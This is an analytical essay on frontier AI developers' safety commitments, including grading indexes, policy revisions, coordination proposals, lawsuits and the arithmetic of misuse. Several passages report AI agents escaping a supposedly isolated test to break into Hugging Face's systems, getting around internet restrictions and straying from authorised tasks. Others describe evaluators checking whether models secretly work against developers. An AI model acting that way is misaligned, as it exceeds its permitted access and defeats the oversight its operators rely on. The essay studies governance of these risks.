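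| Developer | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Summer score (an A is 4.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

Of the eight companies graded in both editions, four got lower grades, three got the same grade and one got a higher one. This is only weak evidence of decline. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, and the institute's text gives it a C+ in one place. The institute kept 35 indicators from the winter edition but added two, on serious incidents and military work, which could have lowered some grades without any change in conduct. A new expert also joined the panel, and each expert can weight the indicators differently. For the first time, xAI did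 not return the institute's survey.

The grades are somewhat better evidence about the race to the top. If careful developers were raising the others' standards, the companies with the lowest grades should be catching up. Meta improved, but xAI and DeepSeek fell from D to F while Anthropic stayed at C+.

The institute campaigns for AI regulation, and one of its indicators is whether a company supports prohibiting superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, so a developer could lose marks even if it had kept every promise it made. But the panel's more specific findings don't depend on views on superintelligence. None of the companies had run a controlled experiment on how much its flagship model would help people cause harm, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. Google DeepMind and OpenAI offer to pay the outsiders who test their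 models, which gives those testers some incentive to report favorable results. OpenAI also disclosed that outside testers finished their work only after its own staff had been using the model widely for some time.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Several developers account for competition in their safety commitments. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in London, found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with frameworks compared their risks with those of competitors, explicitly or implicitly. This could let a company weaken its safeguards if a rival released an equally capable model with weaker ones.

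In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to lower its safety requirements only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and Anthropic's AI could help stop it. It would consult governments first. In October 2024 it broadened the exception. If a rival passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because doing so would add only a little to the existing risk.

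Google DeepMind introduced a similar idea in February 2025, and OpenAI did in April. OpenAI's conditions were the most careful. To relax its safeguards, it would have to confirm what the rival had done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

Meta's definition of critical risk depends on what other models can do. A Meta model counts as a critical risk only if a catastrophe would not occur "without this particular model". If Meta and a rival each had a model that could help a terrorist carry out the same attack, the terrorist could use either, so Meta's definition, read literally, would not count its own model as critical. Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* criticised the thresholds as too narrow for another reason. A model must have every ability that the attack requires, so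 one that helps with a single important step does not qualify.

A reasonable argument for such clauses is that if criminals can already get the same help from a rival's model that lacks safeguards, a developer that keeps its own may lose customers without making anyone much safer.

But before it could safely act on that argument, a developer would need to know that the rival's model is as capable, that its safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own would add little risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can establish any of these reliably. Developers struggle to measure even their own models, and rivals keep some of their safeguards secret. A second unguarded model could also add risk, because criminals may not have heard of the first, may find it hard to use, or may do more damage with both. The argument is weaker still for accidents, because if a chatbot's bad medical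 advice harms a certain share of its users, a second chatbot with the same flaw will harm more people.

Small increases in risk also compound. If six developers in turn each accept a 10% increase in the total risk, it ends up 77% higher, although each could call its own contribution modest. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents several of these companies, has warned of "risk creep".

Williams and colleagues point out that a regulator would hardly let an airline skip safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. They also compare AI developers to a series of asbestos mines that employ the same worker. If exposure at any two mines is enough to make him ill, each owner can say the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would still hold every owner liable.

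Conditional promises can help sustain cooperation, as the threat of retaliation does in the repeated game. The competitor clauses could deter rivals from carelessness in the same way, but only if those rivals feared retaliation and developers could see what the others were doing. When a developer retaliates by weakening its safeguards, the public bears much of the harm.

### What Anthropic changed in 2026

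Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a third version on 24 February 2026. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call this the policy's most significant update yet. The second version had kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of its recommendations for the industry that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

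It still promises to delay "highly capable" models in some circumstances. For now, that term means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

| Situation | Earlier policy | Policy since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | No training or release without adequate safeguards | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
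| All relevant competitors have strong safeguards | The same | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | It might lower its requirements, but would admit the risk and press for US regulation | No promise to delay |

The situation in the last row is probably the most likely. The Future of Life Institute's panel gave xAI's safety framework a D, and a single close competitor with a framework that weak would release Anthropic from the promise in the second row.

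Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. If it stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and it could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Its thresholds had also proved hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high either. More powerful models arrived before longer experiments could finish. The US government had also become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Finally, no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which says that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require government help.

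The last reason is the strongest, because a promise nobody can keep is worth little. But it does not explain why Anthropic gave up its promise to stop, which it could have kept on its own. The first reason does. Yet Anthropic writes that the situation it fears, in which it pauses while careless rivals continue, "has not yet arisen". It weakened its promise because it expected rivals to defect, before any had tested it, much as Bicchieri's theory would predict.

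### Was it ever a firm promise?

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that the company could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But he admitted that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was making commitments it could not later drop. In a discussion of the piece on the website LessWrong, one commenter said Anthropic employees had helped create that impression by telling him in almost every conversation that the policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it.

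Both accounts can be true. The written commitment allowed the developer to abandon it, but some employees talked as if it didn't. A norm depends on what people expect of one another, so what those employees said probably mattered more than the written terms.

There were earlier signs that Anthropic might loosen its requirements. In 2024 it reviewed its first year under the policy and reported several small lapses, including finishing one round of tests three days late and leaving some basic techniques out of others. It judged that the lapses posed little risk, concluded that the policy needed more flexibility, and extended the interval between tests from three months to six. On 14 May 2025 it changed its next security standard to no longer cover sophisticated insiders, which it called a minor revision. Eight days later it announced that the standard was in force.

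A company trying to hide its failures probably would not have published the list from 2024. Still, easing a requirement a week before it takes effect is hard to distinguish from failing to meet it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar complaint in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient".

He also rightly credited the policy with real achievements. Anthropic built filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons because its policy required them, and some other companies have since introduced similar ones. Anthropic kept this promise, which affected a commercial product, at what it describes as a reasonable cost. This suggests that a safety norm can hold when it is moderately expensive. But the company dropped its promise to stop, which could have been ruinous to keep, before it had to act on it.

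Some of the new policy is stricter. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and must let outside experts review the report if the models are highly capable and the public version leaves out a lot. An April update gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, more control over those reviews. Another update that month clarified that Anthropic may still pause whenever it thinks it should. These changes make it easier for outsiders to see what Anthropic is doing, and better detection helps norms survive. But Anthropic still decides whether the benefits of going ahead justify the risks.

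One member of the Future of Life Institute's panel thought that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped commitments to pause. OpenAI and Google DeepMind introduced their competitor clauses in 2025, so Anthropic can't have started the trend in February 2026. However, Anthropic had introduced a broader clause of its own in 2024, before either of theirs. The institute notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed a pause in principle, but only if several companies stop together.

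A developer that drops a promise can still act carefully. After the February revision, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that could find unknown flaws in almost every major operating system and browser and write working attacks that exploited them. A general release would presumably have brought in more money. But the danger was immediate and easy to demonstrate, and many of the likely victims were the kind of businesses that buy Anthropic's products. A developer is less certain to hold back a model whose dangers are speculative.

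### When the customer is the Pentagon

A more public test came the same month, when the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's models and Anthropic refused to allow their use for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, the Pentagon stopped using Anthropic's Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks.

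OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns. Critics replied that OpenAI's agreement left wide scope for military use, including surveillance of American citizens.

Here a company kept a commitment even after losing a contract over it, as companies should under a mature norm. But a mature norm also needs enforcement, which was missing here, since the government punished the company that held out and its competitor OpenAI took the business. OpenAI may have believed that it could protect the same principles from inside the contract, and perhaps it has. Even so, other developers would learn that refusing seriously hurts a company and doesn't deprive the Pentagon of what it wants.

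Customers responded more favourably, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store download chart in the following days. This suggests a refusal can win public support, and some of the new users may have become paying customers. But a few days of downloads aren't enough to tell whether the gain made up for the lost contract, or how much of it came from publicity alone. This dispute was also easy for the public to understand. A safety measure like better defences against insider theft seems much less likely to attract millions of users.

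The limits Anthropic defended were also narrower than they may have sounded. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later faced questions about the company's possible role in an American strike in Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children. According to the Future of Life Institute, he said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had made the final decision.

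Developers had already dropped older commitments. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military use. Some people think democracies need these tools, so the reversal is not necessarily a moral failure. But it is fairly clear evidence that norms can weaken, because a restriction all four companies had shared disappeared within about two years, while the military was becoming an important customer.

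### From promise to duty

Governments have since turned some of these promises into law. The European Union's AI Act imposes obligations on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. These companies can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give regulators a safety framework that meets set criteria. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also regulate frontier developers.

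Broadly, norms came before law. Anthropic says the principles behind voluntary frameworks helped inform the laws in Europe, California and New York, and Mowshowitz agrees that the idea passed from company policy into state law. That supports a modest version of the hope that norms will mature, because legislators could require a practice that some companies had tried and others had copied, instead of inventing one.

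But governments were involved from the start. The White House obtained its commitments two months before Anthropic published its first framework, and the Seoul commitments gave slower companies a deadline. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told Axios that AI companies had stalled meaningful regulation for years, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to make their voluntary commitments law.

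Anthropic now says the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry is probably for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers, and it would like countries to harmonise their rules. Like the steamboat owners who wanted the government to license engineers, it is asking for a common rule because it doesn't think it can follow a strict one alone and still compete.

The new laws may not constrain developers much. If cutting corners on a model would earn a developer an extra $1 billion, a $1 million fine would take away a thousandth of the gain. Stelling and colleagues add that the California law leaves unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework. A developer that wants to avoid fines can write a vague framework, and many already have. Anthropic addresses such requirements in a separate compliance document, so its more ambitious voluntary goals do not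 automatically become legal duties.

Europe's code may even preserve part of the competitor clauses. According to Williams and colleagues, it appears to let a company consider the weaker security of open-weight models when deciding how well to protect its own models. They could not tell whether the same applies to other safeguards.

Legal deadlines do seem to have had some effect. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller safety frameworks as the European and American deadlines approached, though some still lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or anyone with clear authority to stop a release. Mistral, the only European company in the institute's index, ranked last, even though Europe leads in AI regulation. Mistral had not published a framework by June 2026, but European law might still lead it to do so.

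## Can rival developers agree to hold back together?

Anthropic wants outsiders to oversee every frontier developer at once, because it doesn't think it can follow a strict rule alone. Developers could also try to agree on limits among themselves without waiting for a law. Until 2026, nobody had made much progress toward such an agreement.

OpenAI made an early promise to hold back in its April 2018 charter. It feared that the last stage of building AGI would become a race with no time for precautions, so it said it would stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and would help that project instead. It gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as an example of being close.

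OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a qualifying rival could do a lot of good if OpenAI kept it, because having one fewer competitor lowers the risk in most models of AI races. But OpenAI alone decides whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to qualify. By late 2026, the leading companies thought they might be close to automating AI research, and OpenAI was still competing with all of them. The conditions are so loose that OpenAI could easily keep competing without breaking its promise, so rivals can rely on it very little.

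In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if developers refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk. No leading developer announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, that July.

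Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the developers were right to carry on. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that nobody in 2023 could have said what to do with the extra time. Models were then too weak to deceive people well or carry out cyberattacks, so studying those dangers in them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He may be right about research on the models themselves. But developers could have used those three years to work out how to check on one another, which doesn't require a dangerous model. In 2026 they still had no good way to do it.

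### What the Hugging Face incident changed

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test that was supposed to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face's systems, though nobody had asked them to. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

Amodei argued that agents with the same faults and greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within six to twelve months, a group of such agents might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's forecast, and he gave no calculation to support it. But the incident had already shown that a leading company could lose control of its agents in the real world.

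He also urged every frontier developer to act as if the incident had happened to them, since several others, including Anthropic, had experienced similar but less severe incidents. The companies that ran America's nuclear reactors drew much the same conclusion after Three Mile Island.

The incident may also have changed what developers stood to gain from restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can settle on a slower pace only if the risk is high enough, so an accident that convinces rivals of the danger could make restraint possible. Each firm would still need a reason to expect the others to slow down.

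### What the employees asked for

In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies warned that automated AI research might advance capabilities faster than people could understand or control them. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", and that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They didn't ask anyone to slow down, so people who disagree about whether to do so could all sign, which probably helps explain why so many did.

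John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that developers may need to coordinate. With common knowledge, people share an opinion and each knows that the others hold it. The landlords who underestimated one another's tolerance lacked this knowledge. But the employees gave up little by signing, and their signatures didn't commit their employers to anything. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote beside his signature that nobody was willing to stop unilaterally.

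### Amodei's plan and his rivals' replies

On 12 September Amodei proposed that developers slow the rate at which they improve their models. Besides the Hugging Face incident, he cited a sharp acceleration since about the summer, which he attributed mainly to recursive self-improvement, as AI helps to build its own successors. He did not want anyone to halt training. His plan has three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each developer gives a team of outsiders ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments, examine how it trains its models and report incidents.
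- **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other complies.

Anthropic committed to the first step, inspection, whatever its rivals did. Bank regulators have set a precedent by sometimes placing supervisors inside banks to work alongside the staff. Starting with inspection makes sense because developers can hardly rely on one another's promises until someone can detect a breach. However, Anthropic had not yet committed to any particular pace, so the evaluators had no such promise to check.

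Rivals answered quickly. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Musk wrote only "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

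ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, by contrast, implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. He was in effect defending separate decisions by each company, which in Gan's model reduce the risk much less than a common rule does.

### Pauses that each company chose for itself

OpenAI had already slowed down before Amodei's essay. In August it announced that it had paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Six days later it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship.

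In another incident on 20 September, an agent in training got around a restriction on its internet access. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, according to the Press Trust of India. By the end of the month, Reuters reported, it had also shelved the October release of its next Astra model, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in tests.

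Holding back a finished model almost certainly cost OpenAI money. But a company whose agents keep escaping has its own reasons to stop and fix them, so these pauses are weak evidence that OpenAI felt bound by what its rivals expected.

Anthropic's delay in November is somewhat better evidence, because the company said no particular incident had prompted it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. (Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of data.) According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a strongly critical account, Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at spotting misuse. Amodei called the delay very substantial,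 because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would use up half of a three-month lead.

The hold on releases did less commercial harm at first. The Bulgarian news site Actualno, in *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), reports that Anthropic had released its latest frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, earlier the same month. A company that has just launched a product can pause releases for a while without losing many customers.

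Anthropic also requires itself to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed putting speed limits of this kind into law, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators and further measures to pace the frontier. The legal waiting period would be 60 to 90 days.

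Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14-day wait almost absurdly short. He compared Anthropic to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow to 85. If six more generations of models follow once AI starts building its successors, as he assumes, the waits would add only 84 days in total, and Anthropic's researchers could presumably keep using the previous model in the meantime. Amodei called the rule an experiment and a first small step. Its main value may be that outsiders can check it, since a fixed number of days is much clearer than a promise to be careful.

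### What the White House Accord requires

The developers' most formal joint commitment came on 29 September, when President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of checks that each company agreed to set up:

1. Controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and that keep them from hacking into other systems.
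2. An internal team that makes sure those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board, which receives the results and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The Accord is voluntary and carries no penalties. It doesn't require companies to use the same auditor or testing method, or to publish what their auditors find. Companies also seem free to pick a lenient auditor, as drivers picked lenient garages.

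The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that turning the four layers into law might make sense later. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes Zuckerberg calling the Accord "a significant positive step". His support is consistent with his doubts about a slowdown, because the Accord doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

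On 3 December officials met the companies and set dates. According to CNA (2026), the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce how they would introduce the controls. They also committed to having minimum standards for the controls in place by 31 January 2027, and will "aim to" have their board committees meet by then.

The AI companies moved fast by historical standards. They accepted outside auditors from the start and gave themselves three months to hire them, while the chemical industry ran its voluntary code for about sixteen years before it made outside certification compulsory. But hiring an auditor is much easier than doing what the auditor says, and the White House announced no consequence for missing a deadline.

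Gan applied his model to the Accord and concluded that it would not slow the race. Each company remains free to decide how much computing power it spends on making AI more capable, so it gains as much as before by speeding up. He also tested what would happen if audits made safety research more productive. If each month of research taught developers 25% more, the chance of catastrophe in his scenario would fall from 75% to 63% if developers kept the same pace. But racing developers would go faster in response, which would undo about a quarter of that gain and leave the chance at 66%.

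Writing the four layers into law would not change this result, because companies could still choose their own speed. However, if companies ever promised to limit their speed, auditors might do well at confirming to each one that its rivals were keeping the promise. Gan's model leaves this out because its developers can't react to one another and so have no use for the information, but real developers could act on it.

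### How much will the evaluators see?

OpenAI named its first outside evaluators in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out their tasks:

| Evaluator | What it will examine at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns by trial and error) |
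| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models while they train |

OpenAI promised "deep access", including unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and conversations with the researchers responsible. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but Goodfire will also publish its findings. The promised access goes well beyond the late outside testing that the Future of Life Institute criticised.

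Anthropic had also begun working with embedded evaluators by the end of November. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wrote that neither company was giving them the full employee-like access it had promised. He thinks even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect, which makes complete openness expensive and annoying. If so, rivalry limits the inspections meant to make it safer, because an evaluator with full access would see what competitors most want to know. Nuclear operators could inspect one another's plants freely partly because they weren't competing for customers.

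### Is it legal to slow down together?

On 18 September four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI). They allege that the companies broke the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, by agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, and that this makes their subscriptions less valuable. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the subscribers want triple damages and an injunction, and that their complaint relies on press reports and the companies' public statements, with no leaked emails or secret witnesses.

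Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days later Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The subscribers argue that asking for a waiver showed the companies knew the risk, and that going ahead without one showed intent.

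According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, the plaintiffs argue that the law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

The suit exposes a conflict between norms and competition law. A norm spreads when people announce what they will do and what they expect of others, but a court may treat those announcements as evidence of a conspiracy. The safest legal course is for each company to decide alone and say little to its rivals, which would make it much harder for companies to trust one another.

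The subscribers may well lose. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports that the court had not certified a class by early October. Several executives praising the same essay also falls well short of an agreement on how fast to develop AI. The case could still discourage coordination, because a company must take the risk of triple damages seriously.

Companies probably face less legal risk in setting safety standards together than in agreeing to limit their pace. Gan notes that Justice Department guidance applies a "rule of reason" to some joint work on standards, under which the work's benefits can count in its favour. Even so, lawyers have warned that the Accord's regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

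### Who else would have to slow down?

Only the government can grant the waiver Amodei wants, and the President opposes a slowdown. Alberto reports that Trump responded to the essay by saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Trump also called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* in Tom's Hardware. When the Accord was signed, its terms were that the companies would press ahead, project optimism and police themselves, as summarized in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

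Investors are another source of pressure. Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November, and OpenAI plans to do the same. Before its offering, Anthropic repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that the shares rose about 8% in early trading on news that Anthropic's next model would be delayed. Investors seemed unworried by the delay, but one morning's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence. Shareholders may be less patient if a delay lets a competitor get ahead.

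Freedom Bunker reports that Google launched four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, shortly before Anthropic announced its delay. Hassabis had supported pacing in September, but the launches did not break any promise, because the companies had never agreed on what pacing required. Until they do, a developer can support pacing in principle and still move as fast as it likes.

No Chinese developer signed the Accord, and neither did Mistral. Chinese state media dismissed Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold China back, and China Daily complained that it set the rules before saying who could take part. They had some grounds for suspicion, because Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety but also wants tighter limits on its access to advanced chips. But the two governments set up a channel for reporting AI incidents in September, so some cooperation is possible despite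 the distrust.

Amodei says American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. In Gan's illustration, a common rule with no limit on delay makes the takeoff period 51 months longer. If American companies agreed among themselves to hold back, they could use up their whole lead and still gain less than a quarter of that time.

### Caution or self-protection?

Critics suggest that developers may now favor restraint out of self-interest. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a race to the bottom makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed to slow it. A general slowdown benefits the leader by making it harder for rivals to catch up. Karpf concludes that the industry should not set its own pace, even if Amodei's concern is genuine.

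Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, fears that established developers will write rules that only companies with large legal teams can follow. He also asks who would oversee the officials with the power to stop a model. Other critics suspect that the warnings were marketing for Anthropic's share offering.

Pure self-interest doesn't easily explain some of the evidence. Employees at competing companies signed the same statement, including many at companies that were behind. OpenAI gave up sales by shelving a model. Amodei opposes letting federal law block stricter state rules, and he wants AI companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness. A company that only wanted protection from newcomers would probably have asked for a single weak law and immunity from lawsuits.

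Companies can also support a rule out of both caution and self-interest. The steamboat owners who asked for licensed engineers may have had selfish reasons too, but the rules still made steamboats safer. The design of a rule matters more than its supporters' motives. If the waiting period applied only to frontier models, it would mainly affect incumbents. A costly reporting duty for every developer would do more to keep newcomers out.

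Others think the proposals are far too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei says a pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant developer took part. Amodei's answer would show whether rivalry was the main obstacle or whether he wanted to keep going even without it.

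### A norm, a shock or a response to the courts?

The developers' conduct since July may mean that they are forming a norm, reacting to a frightening incident, or trying to stay out of legal trouble.

The legal explanation became more plausible on 16 November, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he blamed a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and created a public nuisance. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem every major AI developer had identified.

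*California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state seeks up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If 80 incidents each counted as one violation, the two OpenAI organisations named in the suit would owe at most $400,000 in total, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court order to change its testing would matter far more, and would be legally binding, unlike the Accord. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

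OpenAI named its four evaluators within days of the suit, but Altman had promised in September to admit evaluators, before California subpoenaed the company in October. OpenAI said only that the agreements also supported its commitments under the Accord, so ITPro goes too far in writing that the company admitted political pressure had forced it to act. Still, OpenAI must have expected lawsuits after its agents broke into another business, even before anyone sued. Both companies also had reason to expect new laws, since Democrats were due to take control of Congress in January 2027.

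The shock of the attack best explains the timing. OpenAI's first pause came within weeks, and Amodei gave the attack as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. Reactions to a shock often fade. The steamboat laws of 1838 and 1852 both followed deadly explosions, but the first led to little more than careless inspections.

There are also signs of a norm. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise on evaluators almost immediately, though no law required either company to make it. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice led them to choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in it. Mowshowitz likes the effect but suspects that some candidates name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. The sanctions that make a norm mature are still mostly missing, and OpenAI's competitors have done less to punish it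 than California has.

Developers' conduct over the next year or two could separate the explanations:

| What happens next | If a norm is forming | If they are reacting to a shock | If they fear the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year passes without a serious incident | Checks stay in place or become stricter | Checks become shorter and rarer | Checks continue while lawsuits and bills are pending |
| The lawsuits end and Congress passes nothing | Little changes | Little changes | Companies do only what their contracts and customers require |
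| A signatory dismisses a critical auditor | The others object publicly or refuse to work with it | Most ignore it | They wait to see whether a regulator acts |
| A rival releases a stronger model early | Most keep to their own delays | Most speed up unless the incident is still fresh | They speed up as far as the law allows |

The explanations can overlap. A shock often starts a norm, and a law can keep the norm in place after people have forgotten the shock. The best evidence of a norm would be a company giving up its lead by holding back when no court order or recent accident forced it to.

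Anthropic will soon face roughly this choice. It has said it will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security and alignment by January. By then Google's newest models will have been on sale for weeks, and Anthropic's new shareholders will be watching what it decides.

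## Does deliberate misuse of AI decline as norms form?

Most people who misuse AI do not belong to the group whose approval upholds norms among developers. Some belong to another group, such as a criminal gang or an intelligence service, that rewards them for what the AI industry condemns.

Misuse also takes fewer people than rivalry does. A norm that 99 people in 100 obey is a success by most standards, but the remaining person may be able to do severe harm alone.

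### The arithmetic of rare misusers

Suppose 1,000 people have a dangerous capability and 1% of them, or 10 people, would misuse it. If norms halve that share to 0.5% while access grows to 10,000 people, there will be 50 misusers, five times as many, even though each person is half as likely to misuse the capability. Norms would have to cut the share to 0.1% to keep the number at 10.

How much this matters depends on the harm. Each fraudster does a limited amount of damage, so a norm that halves their number is well worth having even if growing access hides the benefit. With a weapon that could kill thousands, what matters most is the chance that anyone succeeds. If each misuser has a 5% chance of success, independently of the others, the figures are:

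| People with access | Share willing to misuse it | Misusers | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 40% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 50 | 92% |
| 10,000, with success ten times less likely | 0.5% | 50 | 22% |

Halving the number of misusers lowers the risk only from 99% to 92%. Halving each one's chance of success would lower it by about as much. But engineers can sometimes make an attack ten or a hundred times harder, while disapproval probably rarely makes people a hundred times less willing to attempt one.

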